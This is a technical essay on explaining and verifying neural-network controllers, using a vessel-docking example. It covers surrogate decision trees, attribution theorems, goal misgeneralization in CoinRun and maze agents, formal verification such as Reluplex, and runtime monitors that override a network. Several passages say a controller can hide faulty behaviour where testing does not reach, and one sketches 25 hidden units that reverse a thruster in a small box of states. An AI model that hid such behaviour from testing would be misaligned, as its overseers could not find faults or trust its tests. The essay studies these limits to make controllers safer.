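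The size of the loss ε matters a great deal for a safety requirement. A loss of 0.01 can mean one more failure in every 100 missions. A ferry operator who accepts at most one failed docking in 10,000 could not allow a loss that large, but a loss of one in a million would use only 1% of her limit.

The method also needs the plant's exact transition probabilities. Most of the benchmarks have between 40,000 and 500,000 states, but dividing each of the docking vessel's eight inputs into only ten levels would produce 100 million. Ten levels are also far too coarse for a manoeuvre that ends within centimetres of a quay.

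### Where readable controllers still fall behind

Camera images are the clearest difficulty for readable controllers, but evidence is missing mostly because it is unclear what "readable" would mean for images. A decision tree could test whether pixel 4,017 is brighter than some threshold, but an engineer would learn almost nothing from that test. Vos and Verwer left image-based tasks out of their tests for this reason, so they did not measure a performance gap for cameras.

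Rudin describes a network for recognising birds that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a particular sparrow. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was built from. The model does calculate its answer from these comparisons, but what counts as similar depends on other learned weights that nobody can read. On a vessel, a network might estimate the distance to the quay from the image, and a readable rule might turn that distance into thrust. An engineer could then check the rule, but not whether the distance is right.

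A tree can also become very large when several commands have to work together. If each of the docking controller's five commands needs only five levels, and every combination may be necessary, a single tree with constant leaves needs 5⁵ = 3,125 leaves. Five separate trees need only 25 leaves in total, but the reader has to work out how the thrusters act together. Linear formulas are more compact for some machines. VIPER's tree for the simulated cheetah had 9,757 nodes, while Rajeswaran and colleagues' linear controller for such a robot reached 86% of a network's score with about a hundred gains.

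It is not clear whether a readable controller could dock the vessel as well as the network. The docking trees failed more often, but their builders trained them to copy the network's commands rather than to dock. On the pendulum, most of the loss in performance came from that kind of copying. The continuous-command tasks in Marton and colleagues' comparison have a single command each, and Vos and Verwer's tasks have only discrete actions, so neither study tested a task similar to controlling the vessel's thrusters with five continuous commands.

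### Deploy the copy or explain the network

If the readable copy controls the plant as well as the network does, the developer can install the copy instead of the network. The explanation is then exact, because the rules that people read are the rules that set the thrusters. The invented docking leaf from earlier commands up to 28 kN of forward thrust near the quay. With the copy installed, an engineer who noticed this would not need to check whether the network does the same. She would have found a fault in the vessel's controller, and she could trace it to one formula and correct it.

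Marton and colleagues give an example of such a fault. They trained a decision tree to cross a grid to a goal while avoiding lava, and it succeeded every time. When they read the tree, they saw that it only followed the wall and avoided lava, and that none of its conditions involved the goal. The tree got stuck when they moved the goal and the lava, and so did the networks they tested. After they retrained the tree with the goal and lava in random places, it learned to look for the goal.

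If the copy performs worse than the network, it must give different commands in some of the states it reaches, because two controllers that gave the same commands in all those states would earn the same reward. The copy therefore leaves out the behaviour that makes the network better, which is the reason for wanting the network. A developer with a simulator can at least locate this behaviour. She lets the copy control the vessel, estimates how much reward each of its commands loses compared with the network's, and lists the states with the largest losses. She should not rely on the copy to explain the network in those states.

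She also has to decide what "as well" means. Two controllers can earn the same average reward but differ in how often they collide, and the pole-balancing tree that matched its network's score did so by rapidly reversing the force. Small differences in failure rates take many trials to detect. If the network fails once in 1,000 dockings and the tree twice, she needs about 23,500 simulated dockings of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Marton and colleagues based each score in their comparison on 25 episodes, which is far too few to detect a difference that small.

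Sometimes a small loss in performance is acceptable. A port might accept dockings that take 20 seconds longer in return for a controller that its engineers can check, but not a higher collision rate.

Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes decisions. One would forbid a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task. The weaker rule would suit controllers, since a buyer could then see how much better the black box performs, if at all. But a supplier who wants to sell a network has little reason to train the interpretable alternative well. The linear controller's score on the humanoid nearly doubled within a year because someone found a better way to train it, so a buyer should ask how much effort the supplier put into training the interpretable controller.

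## What can probing from outside not settle?

Exhaustive testing can't replace explanations for most controllers, even if an engineer can send the controller any state and read off its command, because there are too many states to test. Some questions would also stay open after any number of tests, such as how the controller works inside and why training produced it.

### Too many states to check

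Suppose the engineer tries 100 values of each input in every combination. A controller with five inputs needs 100⁵ = 10¹⁰ queries, which take under three hours at a million per second. The docking controller has eight continuous inputs, not counting the contact flag, so it needs 100⁸ = 10¹⁶ queries, or about 317 years. A thousand computers would finish in about four months, but halving the grid spacing would multiply the work by 2⁸ = 256, and they would then need 81 years.

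Even a complete grid leaves the inputs between its points untested. If one input is a distance from 0 to 400 m, its 100 values are about 4 m apart, so an untested distance is up to 2 m from the nearest tested one. If the engineer knows that the thrust changes by at most 5 kN per metre (a Lipschitz bound), she knows the untested command to within about 10 kN, plus similar allowances for the other seven inputs. Without such a bound, the command between two grid points could be anything the thrusters can deliver. She cannot establish the bound from queries alone, because the thrust may change faster somewhere she hasn't measured. She normally has to derive it from the network's weights, which formal proofs about networks also use.

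A network the size of the docking controller is large enough to contain a fault in such a gap. Three hidden units can produce a tent-shaped bump that is zero outside a narrow interval of one input and rises to 1 in the middle. Eight bumps, one for each input, take 24 units in the first layer. One unit in the second layer can add the bumps and subtract 7, so that it switches on only where all eight are above zero. These 25 units, out of 800, could reverse a thruster in one small box of states between the grid points and leave every other command unchanged. This shows only what the architecture allows, and ordinary training probably would not produce such a sharp spike.

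The engineer can get a weaker result by testing states drawn at random. If 3 million random states produce no violation, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that no more than about one state in a million breaks the requirement. The test takes three seconds and needs the same number of queries for eight inputs as for five. But it only limits the share of violating states among those she drew from, and a tiny share can matter a great deal. The last metre before the berth is a very small part of the water within 400 m of it, yet every successful docking passes through that metre.

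### Two controllers that pass the same tests

Evidence underdetermines an explanation when a rival explanation fits the evidence equally well. Suppose, for example, that the berthing point is always 6 m from the quay when a docking controller is trained. If s is the distance left to the berthing point and d is the distance to the quay, then d is always s + 6 near the berth. One controller pushes towards the quay with a force of 2s kilonewtons, and another with a force of 2(d − 6) kilonewtons. They give identical commands in every docking at such a berth, however many dockings are observed.

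Now a port asks the vessel to wait 20 m off the quay and sets the berthing point there. When the vessel reaches that point, the first controller commands no thrust, while the second commands 2 × (20 − 6) = 28 kN towards the quay. One query with s = 0 and d = 20 would have distinguished the two controllers, but their record of agreement gives no reason to try it.

Attributions may not settle the matter either. In one simulated docking, Gjærum and colleagues found that the tree's attributions went mostly to the vessel's position relative to the berth for about the first 250 steps, and after it arrived, mostly to the direction and distance of the nearest obstacle. They consider this correct, because by then the obstacle inputs were changing while the distances to the berth were almost constant. But the tree's attribution formula gives little importance to any input close to zero. The distance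 to the berth was close to zero by then, so it would get little importance even if the network would react strongly to a drift. The attributions do not show whether the vessel would follow the berthing point or the quay if only one of them were moved.

Training can produce controllers that follow the wrong cue. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks on video games in which two goals always coincided, then separated the goals. They call it "goal misgeneralization" when a network keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something other than what its reward was for. In one game, CoinRun, the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the network generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

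Three further experiments used mazes:

- The network learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network still went to the corner.
- It learned to find a yellow diagonal line. Offered a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials.
- It earned a reward for opening chests, each of which used up one key, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

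More training levels of the same kind would not have helped, because both goals would have fitted those too. But when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the network became much better at heading for it. Varying the cheese's position within a region in the corner of the maze worked less well, and the network relied on location until that region was quite large.

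*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the CoinRun failure and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the network to find them anywhere. A later paper named after the game, *CoinRun* (2023), kept the coin on the right in every rewarded level but let the network continue learning, without reward information, in levels with the coin elsewhere. It reports that the network then learned to go for the coin.

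The researchers built these games to make two goals coincide, so the results do not show how often that happens in controllers for physical plants. But a network can score highly in familiar conditions even if it has learned the wrong goal. Testing the CoinRun network on a million more levels with the coin on the right would not have revealed the problem.

### What an attribution says about nearby states

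People often use an attribution to predict what would happen if an input changed. For example, if the distance to the quay has a large negative attribution, a reader might expect more thrust as the distance shrinks. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that such predictions can sometimes be no better than guesses.

Their main theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the actual output minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

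The theorem also requires a rich class of models. The class must contain models that match the original exactly near the state in question, whatever it does there, and follow a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. Networks built from units that are on or off, like the docking controller's hidden units, easily meet this condition. Finally, some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

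The proof needs only models that depend on one input. Suppose two controllers set thrust using only the distance to the quay, and both command −20 kN at 10 m and 30 kN at 100 m. Between 8 and 12 m, the first controller's thrust rises by 1 kN for each extra metre, while the second's falls by 1 kN. With 100 m as the baseline, completeness requires the attribution at 10 m to equal the difference in thrust, which is −20 − 30 = −50 kN for both controllers. An engineer therefore cannot use the attribution to determine whether a small error in the distance sensor would raise or lower the thrust. If the first controller instead commanded 50 kN at 100 m but behaved the same around 10 m, its attribution would change to −70 kN.

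Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result in terms of a test between two hypotheses, such as "raising this input raises the output" and "raising it lowers the output". Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true. Sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both count the worst case over all models in the class. For any test that uses only the attribution,

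specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss, with 0.5 for each, already reaches this limit.

The theorem is about the worst case, so attributions could still usually be right for networks that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular and three image data sets, with ten networks for each. They tested how well attributions could show whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output responded to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient, LIME and a smoothed version of the gradient did much better on some of the tabular data sets, but no method did well on the images. A controller with eight measured inputs is more like the tabular cases, but none of the data sets came from a controller.

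The theorem does not apply to several ways of answering such questions. If the model is linear, the common methods all recover its behaviour. The gradient, which is the slope of the output at the current state, correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change. How small the change must be depends on the network. For the pole controller at full power, the prediction holds until the clipping stops, about 0.19 from the current state.

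The engineer can also change the input and look at the output. Suppose she knows that the output's slope is at most 1 (a Lipschitz bound) and wants to know whether a change of up to 5% in one input can move the output by 1%. If it can, a random change within that range detects the effect with a probability of at least 2 × 0.01/0.05 = 0.4, so five queries find it with a probability of about 92%. For ten inputs at once, the test needs roughly 20,000 queries to exceed 90%, according to Bilodeau and colleagues, and this figure grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The test never gives a false alarm, but it depends on the Lipschitz bound.

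A correct local explanation may reveal nothing about the rest of the controller. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows down which functions the model could be. By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because such a function can have the given slope at one point and do almost anything elsewhere. The paper proves the same for counterfactuals, and for SHAP when the model could be any decision tree. Explanations become informative only when the user already knows that the model belongs to a simpler class of functions.

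If the supplier of a sealed autopilot provides its explanations, the buyer may also be unable to tell whether they are made up. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) studied whether users can detect this by pooling the decisions and explanations they have received and checking them for consistency. With many inputs, this can take an impractically large number of queries, because each explanation applies only to a small neighbourhood. For example, if an explanation covers a tenth of the range of each of eight inputs, and states are spread evenly, only one state in 100 million can be used to test it.

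### When methods disagree

Engineers might hope to detect a bad explanation by comparing several methods. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They expected the methods to agree on the most important inputs, their order and the direction of their effects, but not to produce the same numbers.

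Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods. One measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if two methods put the inputs in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For a network that predicted COMPAS risk scores from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations for some defendants. For a network that sorted news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.

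LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on photographs divided into patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. For individual pixels, integrated gradients and the smoothed gradient had a correlation of 0.001. Random sampling error probably explains little of the disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues ran the sampling methods until more samples made no significant difference, or used far more than the recommended number.

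In 86% of the responses to a follow-up study, participants resolved disagreements between explanation methods with arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve them. When methods disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time. One interviewed data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan under one method and against refusing it under another, and said that the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not the second. That amounts to trusting the explanation that matches one's expectations, which defeats the purpose of checking the model.

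Much of this disagreement does not mean any method is wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that a disagreement is informative only if the methods use the same baseline and kind of variations, and measure the same quantity. For example, the pole controller's LIME weights and Shapley values differed, but neither was wrong.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces the remaining differences between methods to interactions and statistical links between inputs. Suppose a command contains the term 3*ab*, where *b* is 1 or −1 equally often. A method that fixes *a* and averages over *b* gives no credit to *a*, because the two cases cancel. A method that starts from the actual state and averages over *a* gives *a* the full 3*ab*, if *a* is zero on average. If the analyst looks only at states where *b* = 1, both methods give 3*a*.

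Their program therefore uses a small decision tree to split the input space into regions where the methods agree better. On bicycle rental data, three levels of splits left between 2% and 16% of the original disagreement, depending on the model and the pair of methods. The program works best when effects change abruptly, as between working days and holidays. Smooth changes can require so many regions that the result is hard to read. A vessel's distances and speeds vary continuously, so a docking controller might well be a difficult case.

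Another approach changes the network instead of the explanation. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to the training objective, so the developer can choose how much disagreement to accept. This does not help with an existing controller, and agreement does not make an explanation right. SHAP and integrated gradients would both give −50 kN for each of the two invented controllers whose thrust moves in opposite directions near 10 m. An engineer who compared the two methods would find perfect agreement and still not know which way the thrust moves.

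Models that make identical predictions on a data set can still receive different attributions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared such models across 24 data sets. Models of the same type tended to receive similar attributions, but a tree and a linear model could receive very different ones. A method that uses only inputs and outputs would give the same attributions, apart from sampling error, to two models that agreed on every possible input. If the attributions differ by more than sampling error, the models must differ in states outside the data. A surrogate tree that matches the docking network in every recorded state could likewise receive attributions that differ from the network's.

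### Which inputs matter, and why

An attribution describes how a controller's output depends on its inputs, relative to some baseline or within some neighbourhood. Readers easily mistake it for an explanation of how the network works internally, what the controller is for, or why training made it that way.

No number of queries can reveal the mechanism, because different mechanisms can compute the same function. The pole controller's rule is z = 2θ + 0.5ω, clipped to the range from −1 to 1. A network with two hidden units can reproduce it exactly. The first unit outputs z + 1 and the second outputs z − 1, with negative values replaced by 0, and the command is the first output minus the second, minus 1. Another network could contain 100 copies of each unit, each with a hundredth of the original output weight. The two networks give the same command in every state, so they also have the same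 exact Shapley values and the same counterfactuals.

The difference matters if the hardware fails. Suppose the pole is upright and still, and a memory fault sets one of the z + 1 units to zero. The small network then outputs −1, which is full power, while the large one outputs −0.01. An engineer assessing such faults needs to know the mechanism, and can only learn it by looking inside the network or by causing the fault deliberately.

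*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) attributes the problem to ordinary training, which rewards good predictions whether or not they depend on variables that people could use as an explanation. It adds that even faithful explanations can be arbitrary, because many different models perform about equally well. Retraining the docking controller from another random starting point might produce a network that docks equally well but has a different, equally faithful explanation.

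Testing can partly determine a controller's purpose. Langosco and colleagues compare this problem to inverse reinforcement learning, in which researchers infer a reward function from observed behaviour. Some reward functions lead to the same behaviour in every situation, so no test of behaviour can tell them apart. For example, doubling every reward and penalty for docking would not change which controller is best. Other reward functions, such as one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the end of the level, lead to the same behaviour only in the situations observed so far, and a new situation can distinguish them.

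To learn why training produced a behaviour, a developer needs access to the training process. If the docking controller keeps well clear of a pier, the cause could be the 600-point penalty for contact, the obstacle penalty or the states it happened to practise in. Queries to the finished network can show that it keeps clear and which inputs affect this, but not which of these causes was responsible. To test whether it was the obstacle penalty, the developer could retrain the controller several times without that penalty and see whether the behaviour disappears.

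A model can also be built so that probing from outside misses unwanted behaviour.

### Explanations as hypotheses

The best defence of explanations, given these limits, is that they are guesses about the controller that someone still has to test. Atrey and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about saliency maps. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* similarly treats explanations as signals to use alongside debugging, validation and verification.

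Langosco and colleagues tested whether their CoinRun network had learned to move right or to move to the wall at the end of the level. Both explanations fitted all the behaviour they had seen. Evidence from inside the training system suggested that the goal was the wall. The critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values to states just before the wall, and a map of the pixels that most affected its estimate highlighted the wall at least as much as the coin. They then made the wall permeable. If the network was heading for the wall, it should have stopped there or come back. It kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall.

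The test ruled out one hypothesis about the part of the system that chooses moves. It also showed that access to internals does not guarantee the right explanation, because the critic's values would have suggested the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that goals nobody has thought of could also explain the network's behaviour.

A developer can write down two rules that fit the evidence about the docking controller, then test the controller in a state where the rules give different commands. The attributions can help the developer choose which rules to compare.

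*XAudit* (2022) offers some evidence that explanations reduce the number of queries an auditor needs to establish whether a model has a certain property. The worst-case numbers are discouraging, but in its experiments every type of explanation considerably reduced the average. The paper leaves the effect of approximate or incorrect explanations to future work, and those are usually the kind an engineer gets from LIME or a surrogate.

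Whether more queries help depends on what the engineer wants to know:

| Unknown | Effect of more queries | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random error in a LIME or Kernel SHAP explanation | Shrinks; about four times as many samples halve it | Nothing |
| Share of states that break a requirement | The uncertainty shrinks, however many inputs there are | A sample of states that matches real service |
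| Whether any state at all breaks it | Shrinks, but the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of inputs | A Lipschitz bound |
| Which of two rules the controller follows | None where the rules agree; one query can settle it where they differ | An idea of where they differ |
| Effect of a small change, inferred from a SHAP value | None | Changing the input itself |
| Disagreement between methods that measure different things | None | A decision about which quantity matters |
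| Mechanism inside the network | None | The weights |
| Why training produced the behaviour | None | Training records, or retraining under changed conditions |

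## How else can a neural controller be shown or kept safe?

An engineer who has a controller's weights can sometimes prove that the controller meets a requirement in every state within a given range, including states nobody has tested. If she can't prove this or see the weights, she can install a simple monitor that overrides the network when the vessel gets close to danger. Neither method requires anyone to understand how the network chooses its commands.

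### Proving a property of the network

Formal verification uses the fact that the docking network is linear (apart from the final squeeze) for any fixed on-off pattern of its hidden units. A solver can handle each linear problem easily, but trying every combination of 800 units would mean checking 2⁸⁰⁰ patterns, or about 7 × 10²⁴⁰, although most could never occur.

Solvers avoid most of these cases by computing bounds first. The two-unit network that reproduces the pole controller is small enough to show how. With z = 2θ + 0.5ω, its first unit outputs z + 1 and its second outputs z − 1, with negative values replaced by 0. The command is the first output minus the second, minus 1. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the command is at least 0.3 whenever the tilt is between 0.3 and 0.6 and the rate is between −0.4 and 0.4:

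1. The solver bounds z. The tilt contributes between 0.6 and 1.2 and the rate between −0.2 and 0.2, so z lies between 0.4 and 1.4.
2. It bounds the units. The first is always on, with an output between 1.4 and 2.4. The second may be on or off, with an output between 0 and 0.4.
3. It bounds the command. The lowest value these ranges allow is 1.4 − 0.4 − 1 = 0, which is too low to prove the property.
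4. It splits the second unit into two cases. If the unit is off, the command equals z, which is at least 0.4. If the unit is on, the command is exactly 1. The property holds in both cases.

The third step fails because it combines the lowest output of one unit with the highest output of the other, which cannot occur together. Splitting into cases removes that combination. The solver needs to check only two cases instead of four, because the bounds already determine which case applies to the first unit.

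This proof covers every tilt and rate in the range. A narrow spike between test grid points, like the one 25 hidden units could produce in the docking network, would either appear as a counterexample or prevent the proof.

### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to the 45 ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each of which has 300 hidden units. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints, to search for an input that violates the property. It temporarily allows some units' outputs to be inconsistent with their inputs, then repairs these inconsistencies one by one. It splits a unit into on and off cases only after repairing it five times. After splitting about 10% of the units, it could often use bounds on the remaining units' values to determine whether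 each was on or off.

General-purpose solvers did much worse. On eight simple queries with a limit of four hours each, the best of the five solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each. Katz and colleagues then checked ten properties of the networks, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit (low scores are better) | 45 | Proved for 41, in about 110 hours altogether; no answer in time for 4 |
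| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | 36 | Proved for 1; counterexamples for 35 |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved in about 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample |

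The property was too strict for the 35 networks, and the researchers later decided that their behaviour was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away. The last counterexample was a real disagreement between a network and the table it was meant to copy. Simulations had also revealed this disagreement, and the developers planned to remove it by retraining.

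Katz and colleagues also proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A single hidden unit can compute a logical "or" of three inputs that are each 0 or 1:

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

With enough such units, a network can encode any problem from a well-known family of hard logic problems, so a method that could verify every network quickly could also solve all of those problems quickly. The ACAS Xu results suggest that networks trained for control may be much easier to verify.

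### How far verification tools have come

An annual competition compares verification tools on the same problems, using hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 sets, with 3,618 queries in total. These still include 186 queries on the ACAS Xu networks, each now with a limit of 116 seconds. The original ACAS Xu checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

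The networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million, so the docking network's 166,000 is well within the range. Size is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, though. Some queries about the largest network, an image classifier, change only one pixel. Another set uses small versions of a newer image-recognition architecture, with about 70,000 parameters, because that architecture is so hard to verify. For the docking network, the difficulty would depend mostly on how wide a range of states the engineer wanted to cover, since a wider range leaves more units undecided.

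One of the problem sets is directly relevant to surrogates. Its network steers a taxiing aircraft, and a set of linear formulas approximates the network, each in its own region. The query for each region is whether the network's command y always stays within a stated margin of the formula:

A·x + b + lower margin ≤ y ≤ A·x + b + upper margin

The same check on a docking tree would prove its output fidelity rather than only measure it. Suppose a solver proved that one leaf's thrust formula was within 5 kN of the network's thrust everywhere in the leaf's region. If the formula always commanded at least 5 kN of reverse thrust there, the network could not push forward. An engineer could then trust a safe-looking rule without worrying that the tree had averaged away a small area of bad behaviour. The proof may be considerably harder for the docking network, which has eight inputs that vary, than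 for the taxiing network, which has about 203,000 parameters but only four inputs.

A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produces it. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and gives 10 for a right one, and two of its problem sets are designed to expose faulty tools. Most tools calculate with rounded numbers, which can matter when a command is extremely close to a limit. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that rounding kept Reluplex from giving a strict guarantee. In 2026, two researchers took second place with a tool they had built in two months using an AI coding assistant. The tool may be very good, but an assessor would want evidence that it is correct before accepting its proofs in a safety case.

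### Why the plant has to be in the proof

A network can meet its requirement and the vessel can still hit the quay. Suppose a solver has proved that the network commands full reverse thrust whenever the vessel is within 20 m of the quay and approaching faster than 0.2 m/s. If full reverse slows the vessel by 0.05 m/s every second, a vessel that is moving at 1.5 m/s when it comes within 20 m needs 1.5²/(2 × 0.05) = 22.5 m to stop, so it hits the quay at 0.5 m/s.

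Reachability analysis covers the plant as well as the controller. It computes a set containing every state the closed loop could reach from given starting states, then checks that it contains no unsafe states. The computed set is usually larger than the true one, because exact sets are too complicated to calculate, but if it passes the check, the system cannot reach an unsafe state from those starting states.

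The one-number plant from earlier, x(t+1) = 1.1·x(t) + u(t) with u = −0.6x, shows the main difficulty. If x starts between 0.4 and 0.5, then 1.1x is between 0.44 and 0.55, and u is between −0.30 and −0.24. Adding these ranges gives a next state between 0.14 and 0.31. The true range is only 0.20 to 0.25, because u depends on x. The computed range widens by a factor of 1.7 at every step, so after ten steps its width is about 20, even though the plant is quickly settling at zero.

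Dividing the starting range into ten pieces of width 0.01 helps. The computed ranges together then cover 0.194 to 0.256, which is close to the true range. But the analysis has to follow all ten pieces, and the number of pieces multiplies when there are several state variables.

Clavière and colleagues carried out this kind of analysis for ACAS Xu. They assumed that both aircraft were at the same altitude, which leaves 5 of the 45 networks in use. The aircraft with the controller flies at 700 feet per second, and the intruder flies straight at 600. An encounter starts when the intruder comes within 8,000 feet, and a distance below 500 feet counts as a collision. The researchers divided the possible starting positions and headings into 198,764 boxes. For each box, their program repeats these steps for every second of the encounter:

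1. It computes a region that is certain to contain every position the intruder could take, relative to the other aircraft, during that second under the current turn command.
2. It selects the network that belongs to the current command and converts the box of states at the start of the second into ranges for that network's five inputs.
3. It bounds the network's five scores. The controller picks the advice with the lowest score, so if the ranges overlap, several pieces of advice are possible.
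4. It starts a new box for each possible piece of advice, which takes effect in the next second. To stop the number of boxes from exploding, it merges the closest boxes with the same command until at most five remain.

A starting box is safe if none of the regions that follow from it touches the collision circle before the intruder leaves sensor range. If the program could not prove this, it split the box into eight smaller ones and tried again, up to twice.

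After about 12 days on a machine with 24 processor cores, the program had proved safety for 90.3% of the starting states. For the rest, either a collision is possible or the computed regions were too large to rule one out. The proportion proved safe was around 75% when the intruder approached from the front left or front right, and 85% to 100% from other directions. The 90.3% figure is not a probability of safety, because some encounters are more common than others. The proof also applies to only one pair of speeds.

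The same approach would take much more computation for docking. The starting states for ACAS Xu vary only in the intruder's position on the circle and its heading. A vessel has a position in two dimensions, a heading and three velocities. Dividing each of these six numbers into 20 intervals gives 64 million boxes, which would take more than ten years at the same rate. Docking also lasts much longer than the 20 seconds allowed for an encounter, and its commands are continuous rather than a choice of five fixed turn rates.

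Some proofs use a Lyapunov function, a quantity like stored energy that falls at every step until the plant settles, instead of following the plant step by step. For the one-number plant, x² is such a function. Each step halves x and so cuts x² to a quarter, which proves that the plant settles from every starting state. The interval calculation gave a useless answer for this same loop. In one problem set described by Ladner and colleagues, tools must verify such functions for a neural controller of a simulated quadrotor drone. The simulation represents the drone's dynamics with a small network trained to imitate the equations of motion, so a proof would apply to the real drone only as far as the imitation is accurate.

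### When the input is a camera image

A proof needs a written property, which is hard to write for camera images. For example, nobody can define a traffic lane as a condition on pixel brightness. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) point out in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* that the requirement for the whole vehicle is nevertheless obvious, since it must stay in its lane. Their lane-keeping system feeds a network images of 512 × 256 pixels in three colours, or 393,216 numbers per image. From the network's output, the system estimates the vehicle's distance from the centre of the lane and its error in heading. A conventional steering formula turns these two estimates into a steering angle.

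Hsieh and colleagues replace the camera and the network with a simpler model. For each true position, the model gives a range of estimates the network might produce. For example, when the car is 0.3 m left of centre, the range might be 0.1 to 0.5 m. The middle of each range comes from a linear formula fitted to data. The researchers base the width on the safety requirement, making each range as wide as possible while a program-analysis tool can still prove that the car stays in its lane.

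The proof therefore holds only if the real network's estimates fall inside the ranges, and Hsieh and colleagues could test this only statistically. The match exceeded 90% in some conditions, but in parts of the state space the safe ranges did not fit the network's estimates very well. An occasional estimate outside the range may do no harm, because a car moves little between two images, but a 90% match falls far short of guaranteeing safety. In practice, the method may be most useful for identifying the positions, lighting and road surfaces in which the camera network is least reliable.

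### Overriding the network at run time

Runtime assurance lets the network control the vessel only while a simpler controller could still rescue it. Its designers must define the unsafe states, and they need a recovery controller they trust and a monitor that switches to it before the vessel is in danger.

For docking, recovery could mean full reverse thrust. Suppose that the monitor checks once per second, and that the thrusters can speed the vessel up or slow it down by at most a = 0.05 m/s every second. In the worst case, the network accelerates towards the quay until the next check. With an approach speed v and a distance d, the monitor should switch if

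d ≤ v + a/2 + (v + a)²/(2a)

The first two terms are the distance covered in the next second, and the last is the distance needed to stop afterwards. The monitor takes over about 12 m from the quay at 1 m/s, about 3.6 m at 0.5 m/s, and 0.85 m at 0.2 m/s. In this model the vessel cannot hit the quay, whatever the network commands. The proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it still holds after retraining.

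The monitor depends on the plant model. If a current halves the braking, the vessel needs about 6.6 m to stop from 0.5 m/s, and the monitor would act 3 m too late. The designers would have to assume the worst current the vessel is meant to operate in, which would make the monitor intervene more often on calm days.

Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, studied this drawback for a simulated six-rotor drone that has to stay inside a box of airspace. Its recovery controller switches off the rotors and opens a parachute, which ends the mission. Without a monitor, the drone left the box in about a quarter of flights simulated with random winds.

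A simple monitor opens the parachute when the drone comes within a fixed distance of the edge of the box it must stay in. If the distance is short, the parachute often opens too late. If it is long, the monitor ends flights that would have stayed inside, such as those parallel to the edge. Lazarus and colleagues therefore trained a monitor by reinforcement learning, with a penalty of 1 for leaving the box and a smaller penalty α for opening the parachute. If the parachute always works and can't be used later instead, opening it is worthwhile when the probability of leaving exceeds α. With α = 0.1, for example, preventing one escape is worth up to nine unnecessary landings.

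The simulator has more than 250 variables, but the monitor uses a weighted sum of only nine: the distance to the edge and the speed in three directions, the wind in two, and whether the parachute is already open. The researchers chose a linear rule because a neural network would have made the monitor as hard to verify as the controller it supervises. Training the monitor was difficult because ordinary trial and error opened the parachute in every flight. Even a 1% chance of opening it at each step would end 99.3% of 500-step flights that way. The researchers therefore started from recorded flights that used the fixed-distance monitor.

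The learned monitor gave a better trade-off between safety and completed missions than the fixed distance. But the comparison is based on success rates in a simulator, and the readable rule came without a proof that it always acts in time. The simulated parachute also affects only vertical motion, whereas a real one would drift with the wind, perhaps out of the permitted area.

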